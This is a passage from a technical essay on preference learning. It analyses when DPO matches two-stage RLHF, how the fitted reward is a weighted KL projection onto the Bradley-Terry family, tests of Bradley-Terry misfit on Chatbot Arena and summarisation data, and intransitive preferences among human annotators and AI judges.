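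Most language-model datasets fall far short of even the weaker condition. If each response appears in only one record, an unrestricted model can lower the loss on every record by widening the gap between its two responses without limit. The proposition is therefore best read as describing the true preference probabilities, or a dataset with many judgements of each pair.

Policies and rewards must also be unrestricted, because the proof assumes that every reward function has a corresponding available policy and vice versa. Both methods must also use the same comparisons, in the same proportions, with the same reference policy and $\beta$. If any of these conditions fails, the two methods can produce different policies.

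Even when the conditions hold, there may be more than one optimum. Suppose the reference policy can generate C but no annotator compares C with anything. The data then don't constrain C's reward, and a range of policies minimises the DPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for a different loss. DPO and two-stage RLHF still have the same set of optima, but two training runs can end at different optima in that set.

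### Why the strong reading fails

The strong reading holds only if some reward produced the data, and in the A, B, C example none did. The policy (0.651, 0.246, 0.103) is optimal for rewards of 0.46, 0 and −0.46, but these numbers come from the fit and do not describe any annotator's reward. More data would only make the estimates more precise.

The strong reading can fail even when annotators do share a reward, as in the earlier probit case, where DPO learns distorted gaps.

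*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO does not in general find the optimal policy for the average reward across annotators. This average exists even when the annotators' pooled choices fit no Bradley-Terry model, so a defender of DPO could propose it as an alternative target. That would be a new claim needing its own proof, because the weak reading only relates DPO to the fitted reward.

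### The KL projection

What, then, is the fitted reward? Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general answer. Take one pair of responses, and suppose annotators prefer the first with probability $p$ while the model predicts $q$. The average loss on this pair is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

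Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the annotators' choice, which measures how unpredictable that choice is, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can only reduce the divergence.

For a single prompt, number the responses and let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that annotators prefer response $i$ to response $j$. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that involve this pair, whichever response wins. These shares make up the comparison distribution. Adding up the losses gives

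$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = \text{constant} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\big\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big).$$

The fitted model is therefore the KL projection of the true preference probabilities onto the Bradley-Terry family, weighted by the comparison distribution. By Proposition 4, the DPO policy's implicit reward gives the same projection.

This divergence compares predicted and true preferences, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF compares two policies. The reference policy and $\beta$ affect only the step that turns the fitted rewards into a policy, not the projection. Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy follow the fitted rewards more closely, including their errors.

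In the A, B, C example, the entropy contributes 0.613 to the average loss and the divergence contributes 0.030. Guessing 50-50 on every pair would give a loss of 0.693, so the best Bradley-Terry model achieves about 62% of the possible improvement over guessing.

### Fitted and observed wins

To find the projection, differentiate the loss with respect to each reward. The term for responses $i$ and $j$ has derivative $w_{ij}\big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - p_{ij}\big)$ with respect to $r_i$. At the minimum, these derivatives must add up to zero for each response, so

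$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, \sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, p_{ij} \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

The left-hand side is the share of all comparisons that the fitted model predicts response $i$ will win, and the right-hand side is the share that it actually wins. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore matches the total wins of every response, even if its predicted win rate is wrong for every individual pair. The loss is convex in the rewards, so any rewards that satisfy this condition minimise it.

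Suppose each response in the example is compared once with each of the other two. A wins 0.73 + 0.60 = 1.33 comparisons on average, B wins 1.00 and C wins 0.67. The fitted model predicts 0.614 for A over B, 0.614 for B over C and 0.716 for A over C, which gives the same totals. It underestimates the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A by 0.116 each. These errors form a cycle, so they cancel in each response's total.

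*Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) describes the win totals as the natural sufficient statistic of the Bradley-Terry model, which means that the fit uses only these totals and the number of times each pair was compared. A second group of annotators could have preferences of exactly 0.614, 0.614 and 0.716. DPO would learn the same policy from both groups, even though the Bradley-Terry model would be correct only for the second.

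Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 responses. They started with preferences that followed a Bradley-Terry model, then added cycles that left every response's win total unchanged. The true rewards ranged between −1 and 1. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards had a typical error of 0.10 on the original data and 0.07 on the altered data. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities, however, was 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 on the altered data. The experiment supports the theory, but it does not show how large such errors are in real preference data, because the researchers chose the cycles themselves.

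The condition on wins also shows how the fit ranks responses. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. A response's Borda count is its average win probability against that distribution. In the fitted model, this average is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted reward. Shirali and colleagues prove this for DPO's implicit reward.

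Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a small experiment with four responses. The fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75, while the first beats the second with probability 0.99 and loses to the third with probability 0.75. They report that DPO chose the first response at one setting, and attribute this to the 0.99 probability. But if every pair is compared equally often, the fourth response wins 2.25 of its three comparisons on average and the first wins only 1.49, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives the fourth a higher reward. With their uniform reference policy, the exact DPO optimum must then favour the fourth. Their result may instead come from uneven sampling or incomplete training.

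### Why the comparison distribution matters

The shares $w_{ij}$ appear in the condition on wins, so changing which pairs annotators compare can change the fitted rewards. Suppose that in the A, B, C example 45% of comparisons are between A and B, 45% between A and C, and 10% between B and C. This would happen if a model generated A about 69% of the time and B and C about 15% each, and developers discarded pairs of identical responses. Annotators prefer B to C with probability 0.73, but the fitted model now ranks C slightly above B because C does better than B against A and 90% of comparisons now involve A.

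Collecting more data in the same proportions would not fix this, because every pair already appears and the calculation uses the exact preference probabilities. Shirali and colleagues likewise stress that DPO still depends on sampling even with complete coverage and unlimited data.

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the true rewards make the divergence zero for every pair, so they are optimal whatever the weights, provided the comparisons link all the responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this invariance fragile because it relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

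The converse also holds. If developers draw both responses independently from a distribution $\mu$, the condition on wins becomes

$$\sum_j \mu_j \big(\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) - p_{ij}\big) = 0 \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

The same rewards can satisfy this under every $\mu$ only if each term in brackets is zero, which would mean the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. So whenever the model is wrong, some change in sampling will change the fitted rewards, though the effect may be small and may not alter the ranking.

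Coverage still matters when the model is right. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data cannot show how A compares with C. If a few comparisons link the two pairs, recovering the true rewards is possible but may take a lot of data.

The effects of poor coverage and of a wrong model are hard to separate in real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF to 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback itself. They attribute the differences to how well each training set covers the test comparisons and to the size of the learned reward gaps. Misspecification could also contribute, because a wrong model can learn different rewards from different sets of pairs. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because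 the datasets also differ in subject matter and in how their labels were produced.

The dependence on sampling is a particular problem when developers train in rounds, using the latest policy to generate the next set of responses. Each round changes the comparison distribution. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, this can change the rewards learned in the next round, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues find that such training can oscillate indefinitely in some settings.

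## When preferences fit the model, and how to measure the misfit

Under a Bradley-Terry model, the preference log-odds sum to zero around every triple of responses, so anyone who knew the true preference probabilities could check with simple arithmetic whether they fit the model.

### The triple condition

Fix a prompt and write $f(y,y')$ for the preference log-odds of $y$ over $y'$. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so $f(y',y) = -f(y,y')$, provided that annotators ignore the order in which they see them. In their Lemma 6, Wills and colleagues prove that rewards with $f(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$ exist if and only if

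$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0 \qquad \text{for all } y_1, y_2, y_3.$$

If the rewards exist, each of the three appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. For the converse, pick any response $y_0$ as a yardstick and define $r(y) = f(y,y_0)$. Applying the condition to $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ gives

$$f(y,y') = -f(y_0,y) - f(y',y_0) = f(y,y_0) - f(y',y_0) = r(y) - r(y').$$

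A different yardstick would only shift every reward by the same amount.

The proof uses the log-odds of every response against the yardstick, so checking triples may not be enough if annotators compare only some pairs. Suppose they compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. No triple is complete, but a Bradley-Terry model still requires the four log-odds to sum to zero around the loop. When pairs are missing, the condition has to hold around every closed loop of comparisons.

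### Why a consistent order is not enough

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with probability 0.7. As in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, the order is clear but the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of a 0.7 preference are 0.847, so the sum around the triple is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847 instead of zero. For the sum to be zero, annotators would have to prefer A to C with probability 0.845.

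These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as the stronger of the preferences for A over B and B over C. Here all three are equal. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that this is the strictest of three standard transitivity conditions, and that every model based on score differences, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's, satisfies it. The converse is false, because the 0.7 preferences satisfy the condition but no increasing link can fit them, for the same reason as in the earlier example.

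### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues turn the triple condition into a measure of misfit called triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}(f)$. For a given prompt, they draw three responses independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons, add up the log-odds around the triple, and square the sum. Triangle-curl is the average of this square over triples and prompts. Squaring is necessary because the sum changes sign when the direction around the triple is reversed. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, ignoring pairs that have no chance of being drawn.

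In the 0.7 example, suppose each draw is equally likely to give A, B or C. All three responses differ in 2/9 of triples, and the squared sum for those triples is 0.718. The sum is always zero for triples with a repeated response, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × 0.718 ≈ 0.160.

The name comes from combinatorial Hodge theory, which Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye applied to ranking in 2011. The theory treats log-odds as a flow along the edges of a network whose nodes are the responses. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the part of the flow that runs from higher scores to lower ones, but no set of scores can produce the rest, which circulates around loops. If every pair of responses has log-odds, any circulation shows up in triangles. If some pairs are missing, some of the flow may circulate only around longer loops, as in the ring of four.

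In the score part of the flow, each response's score is its average log-odds against a randomly drawn response. In the example, the scores for A, B and C are 0.565, 0 and −0.565. The gaps between these scores are smaller than the actual log-odds by 0.282 for A over B and for B over C, and larger by 0.282 for A over C. The remainder is a pure cycle, with log-odds of 0.282 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

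Annotators who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.57, would have exactly this cycle and no score part. Their triangle-curl would also be 0.160, although their preferences have no order. Triangle-curl measures how far preferences are from a Bradley-Terry model, and a large value does not imply that the preferences are cyclic.

### Bounds on the excess loss

How much does the misfit cost DPO? The natural measure is its excess loss, the part of its loss above the entropy of the annotators' choices. Write $s$ for a score function, $\Delta_s$ for the difference between its scores for two responses, and $s^*$ for the average log-odds score described above. Theorem 9 of Wills and colleagues states that the smallest excess loss within a class $\mathcal{S}$ of score functions is at most

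$$\frac{1}{8}\,\inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s - \Delta_{s^*})^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f).$$

The constants come from two facts. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error of $e$ in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most $e^2/8$. The circulating part of the log-odds has a mean square of $\mathcal{I}(f)/3$ and is orthogonal to every score difference, so its mean square adds to the mean squared error from the scores.

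A lower bound also requires the loss to have a minimum curvature. It does if the true preference probabilities and all the model's predictions lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2. The excess loss is then at least $\delta^2\,\mathcal{I}(f)/6$.

In the 0.7 example, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 0.64 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.76 for A over C. Its excess loss is 0.0056. The upper bound is 0.0066, and with predictions limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, the lower bound is 0.0011.

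The bounds are much less informative when preferences are strong. With $\delta = 0.01$, the curl terms in the two bounds differ by a factor of 2,500. Once triangle-curl exceeds about 16.6, the upper bound is weaker than the trivial bound from guessing 50-50 on every pair. Both bounds also assume that the log-odds have a finite average square. This rules out annotators who always give the same answer for a given pair, such as a deterministic AI judge, because their log-odds are infinite and their triangle-curl is undefined.

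A larger network reduces only the term that depends on $\mathcal{S}$, because its score differences still sum to zero around every triple. Wills and colleagues give a bound for networks built from rectified linear units, a standard component, assuming that $s^*$ is bounded and reasonably smooth. The capacity term goes to zero as depth and width grow, while the triangle-curl term stays the same.

However, the capacity term is only guaranteed to shrink very slowly as the network grows. If the prompt and response together form a 100-dimensional input and the scores have the highest smoothness that the theorem covers, halving the term takes roughly a 34-million-fold increase in depth times width. The result is better read as showing that enough capacity exists than as a guide to network size. With finite data, the bound gains a third term for estimation error, which can increase as the network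 grows. The bound also applies to networks that output scores directly, whereas actual language models can restrict the policy in other ways.

### Contextual preference accuracy

An excess loss of 0.0056 is hard to interpret, so Wills and colleagues relate it to contextual preference accuracy (CPA). CPA is the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. Comparisons where the ratio is unchanged count as half. CPA is therefore the accuracy of the implicit reward as a predictor of annotators' choices. It cannot reach 100% if annotators disagree. On a pair where they favour one response 70% of the time, the maximum is 70%.

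The calibration bound is

$$\text{best possible CPA} - \text{CPA} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}.$$

To see why, let $p$ be the true preference probability for a pair and $q$ the predicted one. The policy loses accuracy only if $q$ equals 1/2 or is on the opposite side of 1/2 from $p$, and the drop is then at most $2|p-q|$. Pinsker's inequality bounds $|p-q|$ by the square root of half the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with these probabilities. Because the square root is concave, the same bound holds when $|p-q|$ and the KL divergence are each averaged over pairs.

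The bound limits how far CPA can fall short of its maximum, but doesn't show that it falls short at all. In the 0.7 example, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 10.6 percentage points, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks all three responses correctly, so there is none. Misspecification did reduce CPA in the earlier example where 90% of comparisons involved A and the fit put C above B, giving 62.6% against a possible 67.2%.

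*Mind the Gap* concludes that minimising the DPO loss gives no guarantee about ranking errors, which is compatible with the calibration bound despite appearing to contradict it. The proof uses two near-synonymous responses that every model in the class scores almost equally, and a label that always favours one of them. A model that scores them exactly equally has nearly the lowest loss in its class but fails to rank the pair. The calibration bound, however, measures excess loss against the best of all predictors, not the best in the class. By that measure the model's excess loss is 0.69, which is too large for the bound to limit ranking errors at all. The case is also rather artificial, since people rarely have unanimous preferences between near-synonyms.

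Neither CPA nor the calibration bound measures the quality of generated text. CPA depends only on the signs of the implicit reward gaps. Shrinking every gap in a trained policy to a thousandth of its size would leave CPA unchanged, but the policy would then generate text almost exactly as the reference policy does. CPA is also averaged over the responses in the comparison data, and the trained policy may generate text unlike any of them.

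### Data that fit by construction

Pukdee and colleagues approach the same question through the records instead of the annotators. For a fixed prompt, let $P(y,y')$ be the probability that a record has $y$ as the preferred response and $y'$ as the rejected one. Their Proposition 4.2 shows that the preferences in the records fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

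$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that occurs. The reward is then $\log h$.

One way to satisfy this condition is to draw the two responses independently. Suppose the preferred response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one from $p_-$, with neither draw affecting the other once the prompt is fixed. Pukdee and colleagues call this positive-negative conditional independence. It gives

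$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')},$$

so a Bradley-Terry model always fits, with reward $r(y) = \log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$. This is the first half of their Theorem 4.4. The second half is a weaker converse: for any preferences that fit a Bradley-Terry model, there is some independent way of generating records with the same preferences. Actual records need not have been generated that way. When annotators choose between two responses drawn from one model, the winner and loser are generally dependent, even if the annotators follow Bradley-Terry perfectly.

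Developers can produce independent records by taking every preferred response from a "good" generator and every rejected one from a "bad" generator. Suppose the good generator produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bad one with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Among records that pair A with C, A is the preferred response 97% of the time. Bradley-Terry rewards of 1.79, 0 and −1.79 for A, B and C fit every pair exactly. Because no person judged the responses, the records would be the same even if everyone liked C best.

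The Olmo 3 pairs resemble this recipe, with one response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the other from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. If the developers sampled the two responses independently and kept every pair, the data fit a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's. A good fit would then be evidence of how the developers built the dataset, not of human preferences. The two responses in each Apertus 1.5 pair, by contrast, are dependent because a judge model picked them as the best and worst from a shared pool.

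*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) had earlier derived the same reward for what it calls synthetic two-policy preference data. Its method turns one sentence of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss, into training pairs. The rejected response is the base model's ordinary answer, and the preferred response is a revised answer. If the base model is also the reference policy, the optimal policy is proportional to $p_-\,(p_+/p_-)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, DPO reproduces $p_+$, the generator of preferred responses. Smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerate the difference between the two generators. In the three-response example, $\beta = 0.1$ produces a policy that gives an answer other than A in about one case in 20 million.

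But their data do not quite meet the independence condition, because the model sees the rejected answer when it writes each revision. This kind of dependence can make the data impossible for a Bradley-Terry model to fit. For example, if revision always turned A into B, B into C and C into A, the recorded preferences would form a perfect cycle.

### Tests on chatbot votes

When people make the choices, detecting misfit requires a statistical test. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, calculate how small a misfit any test can reliably detect. With $n$ items and $k$ judgements of every pair, the smallest detectable misfit, measured roughly as the typical error in a preference probability, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so quadrupling either $n$ or $k$ halves it.

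Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the approach to other link functions. Their test fits the model to half of the judgements, then uses the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true and fitted probabilities. They simulate data from models that fit and set the rejection threshold at the value that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

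They applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. About 10% of random splits exceeded the threshold when the data included few chatbots, rising to about 60% with the 21 most frequent chatbots. The splits reuse the same votes, so their results are not independent. The test also treats "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, so it would count a habit of favouring the first answer as misfit.

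Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, show more clearly where Bradley-Terry fails. They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots and labelled pairs in advance as versions of one model, different sizes within one generation, other models from the same laboratory, or unrelated. They then modelled the log-odds as the score gap times a multiplier that could differ between groups. Relative to unrelated pairs, the multiplier was 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. The likelihood-ratio statistic against plain Bradley-Terry was 177.6 on three degrees of freedom, or 104 after a correction for extra variability in the votes. Either figure is very strong evidence of misfit. Newer votes, from 2025, gave weaker evidence in the same direction.

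For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons should sum to zero, but they are off by about 0.19 around the loop from the larger Llama to the smaller, through the other chatbots and back. This may be because similar chatbots share most of their quirks, so users compare them on the few details that differ and identify the better one more reliably. Unrelated pairs fit Bradley-Terry closely, and correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard.

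The platform's paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), uses Bradley-Terry scores with error estimates that remain valid when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. These estimates help avoid overstating the precision of the fitted scores, but the scores can still give the wrong odds for a particular pair of language models.

Chatbot votes are also an imperfect guide to DPO, because each score covers a chatbot's answers to many prompts, while DPO's implicit reward applies to one answer to one prompt. Pooling prompts can create misfit on its own. Suppose half of the prompts are about coding, and chatbot A is good at everything, B is good at everything except coding, and C is good at nothing. If good answers have a reward of 3 and bad ones have a reward of 0, a Bradley-Terry model can fit the preferences on each prompt exactly. Across all prompts, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate.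 Under a Bradley-Terry model, those two rates imply that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%.

### Why preference datasets are hard to test

Bakshi and colleagues also tried a test on individual responses. They used a dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, which has 177,467 human comparisons of summaries of 21,462 texts, mostly Reddit posts. Many summaries appear in several comparisons, so the data contain some of the loops that a test requires. Comparisons between two samples from the same policy gave a multiple of 1.17, which would mean that DPO, with its single $\beta$, misjudges reward gaps between similar responses. But the estimate was only 1.02 in the training portion alone, and among pairs of model-written summaries the multiple fell as the summaries became more similar, contrary to the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

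Most preference datasets do not allow even this. Sun and colleagues point out that they typically compare each response only once, which leaves no triples to check. Makur and Singh's 2025 statistic requires at least two judgements of a pair in the half of the data used for testing, so a dataset with one label per pair would contribute nothing to it. Full rankings like InstructGPT's do contain triples, but a single ranking is always consistent with itself and gives no estimate of the underlying probabilities.

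A direct test would need about 156 judgements of each of the three pairs, all for one prompt, to detect the misfit in the 0.7 example with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

Wills and colleagues leave an estimator of triangle-curl to future work. Estimating each pair's log-odds and squaring the sum would overstate the misfit, because random error inflates the square. With 20 judgements per pair in the 0.7 example, the error would add about 0.71 to the squared sum, roughly doubling its true value of 0.718. With one judgement per pair, every estimated log-odds would be infinite. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* describes a Bayesian model that separates the score part of the log-odds from the circulating part, which could be a starting point. For language-model data, any such method would also have to share information between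 prompts, because each prompt has so few judgements.

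## Intransitive preferences

Preferences are intransitive when annotators prefer A to B and B to C, but do not prefer A to C. If they prefer C to A, the three preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit a cycle because its rewards rank the responses, and no ranking agrees with every preference in a cycle. The same is true of models with any other increasing link function. A cycle can arise from one person's judgements or from the pooled judgements of several people who are each consistent.

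### One judge with several criteria

Suppose a judge cares about both accuracy and brevity. Answer A has 100 words and three errors, B has 200 words and two errors, and C has 300 words and one error. The judge picks the shorter answer if the two differ by only one error, and the more accurate answer if they differ by two or more. This judge prefers A to B and B to C for brevity, but prefers C to A for accuracy.

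*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) lists comparison on several dimensions as one of three standard explanations of intransitivity, and cites a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky for it. The judge in the example is careful and would give the same answers again, so collecting more judgements would confirm the cycle instead of averaging it away.

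*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using triples to check an annotator's consistency, but notes that this assumes fixed criteria. An instruction such as "choose the better answer" lets annotators judge each pair by whatever differs most, so a cycle is weak evidence of carelessness.

### Majorities of consistent judges

Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785. Chawla and Thompson trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

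Developers rarely hold a vote on each pair, but the cycle also appears if they send each pair to one randomly chosen annotator. A is then preferred to B with probability 2/3, as is B to C and C to A. The log-odds of these three preferences sum to 2.08, whereas a Bradley-Terry model requires them to sum to zero.

Pooling can only produce fairly weak cycles. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2 and cannot all exceed 2/3. A cycle with probabilities of 0.8 therefore requires some annotators whose own judgements are intransitive. Noise in the annotators' choices weakens the cycle further. If each of the three annotators follows a Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, the pooled probabilities fall to 0.53.

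Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the probability of having no majority cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three annotators, who each draw a strict ranking at random from a family of distributions that includes the uniform one.

The theorem concerns whether any cycle exists among the responses, so it gives little information about how common cycles are. If three annotators each rank the responses uniformly at random, a given triple has a majority cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so we would expect about seven cycles even though 94% of triples have none. Real annotators presumably agree more than random rankings do, which would make cycles rarer.

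Liu and Long's paper also uses a weaker notion of fit than the Bradley-Terry model. It counts preferences as representable by a reward if some reward function gives the majority's choice the higher reward in every pair. The earlier 0.7 example passes this test but does not fit a Bradley-Terry model.

### A cycle under DPO

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons. Equal rewards reproduce these totals, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference. Its loss is 0.693, the same as predicting 0.5 for every comparison, while a predictor using the true probabilities would reach 0.500.

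Now suppose 60% of comparisons are between A and B, 20% between B and C, and 20% between C and A. This would happen if a model generated A and B three times as often as C, and developers discarded pairs of identical responses. C still wins half of its comparisons, so its fitted reward must lie midway between those of A and B. Write $t$, 0 and $-t$ for the rewards of A, C and B. A wins 52% of all comparisons, so matching fitted and observed wins gives

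$$0.6\,\sigma(2t) + 0.2\,\sigma(t) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52,$$

and $t$ is about 0.36.

| Preference | Share of comparisons | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 20% | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| C over A | 20% | 0.80 | 0.41 |

DPO's policy generates A with probability 0.46, C with 0.32 and B with 0.22. This ranks A above C and C above B, although annotators prefer C to A and B to C, each 80% of the time.

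A leads only because of how the comparisons are distributed. If 60% of comparisons were between B and C instead, B would lead, and if 60% were between C and A, C would lead. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases. Under the weak reading of the equivalence, two-stage RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO in each case.

Moving away from the reference policy doesn't raise the win rate against it either, because the reference policy is uniform and every response wins half of its comparisons against a uniform policy. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes the DPO policy answer A 97% of the time, but it still wins only 50% of comparisons against the reference policy and loses 79% against a policy that always answers C. No single response is best in this example, and some objectives for cyclic preferences, such as Nash learning, target a mixture of responses instead.

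### The four-response example

The earlier four-response experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also involves a cycle. The table below gives their probabilities that each row's response beats each column's. The last two columns add the expected wins and the Bradley-Terry rewards if annotators compare every pair equally often.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | Wins out of 3 | Fitted reward |
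|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | – | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.49 | −0.02 |
| $y_2$ | 0.01 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.01 | −0.54 |
| $y_3$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.27 |
| $y_4$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | 2.25 | 0.83 |

The first three responses form the cycle. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO reportedly picked $y_1$, while identity preference optimisation (IPO), the alternative loss the paper proposes, picked $y_4$.

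The paper attributes DPO's choice to the 0.99 probability, but this cannot be the reason under equal sampling. The exact DPO optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives $y_4$ a probability above 99.9%. Raising the 0.99 to 1 would bring $y_1$ to only 1.5 expected wins, far below $y_4$'s 2.25. IPO's optimum depends on each response's average win probability, so it also ranks $y_4$ first. Even summing log-odds, which would give the 0.99 much more weight, yields 2.40 for $y_1$ and 3.30 for $y_4$.

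Early stopping is also an unlikely explanation. The implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_4$ are equal at the start of training, and whenever they are equal, the gradient raises $y_4$'s reward relative to $y_1$'s. With equal sampling and small gradient steps, $y_1$ therefore never overtakes $y_4$.

Uneven sampling could produce the reported result, but only if it were quite extreme. If developers draw both responses independently from one distribution, $y_1$ gets the highest reward only if $y_2$ makes up at least 51% of the draws, or at least 58% if the other three responses are equally common.

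A small dataset could also lead DPO to favour $y_1$ by chance. The paper's two neighbouring experiments used datasets of only two or three comparisons. With one judgement for each of the six pairs, $y_1$ would win all three of its comparisons about 6% of the time, and DPO would then favour it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues do not state how they sampled comparisons for this run and did not release their code, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The run shows that DPO can pick $y_1$ on some dataset or sampling scheme. It does not show that the DPO objective favours $y_1$ under equal sampling, or that DPO and IPO rank different responses first when given the same exact probabilities.

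### How often judgements are intransitive

Most measurements of intransitivity come from language models used as judges to compare two responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied user requests. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, in both orders and with two calls per order. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three answering models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21% to 23%, regardless of the quality gaps. Choosing at random for each pair would give intransitive preferences 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance.

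These cycles largely disappeared after averaging. GPT-4-Turbo's win rates for 20 models, averaged over all instructions, contained none. Some cycles appeared when the researchers used a single call with the answers in random order, which suggests that part of the intransitivity came from position bias.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o was intransitive in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. They treat a triple as untestable if one answer wins both of its comparisons, because the third comparison cannot complete a cycle. This probably makes their rates higher than they would be over all triples. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tests Llama 3 judges, uses a different definition and counts a triple as intransitive whenever the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer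 A to C.

Stronger judges tend to be more transitive. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also finds less intransitivity for GPT-4o than for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. All of these judges are much weaker than today's best models, so current rates may be lower. In the same paper, however, letting judges reason before comparing two answers made them more accurate but also more intransitive.

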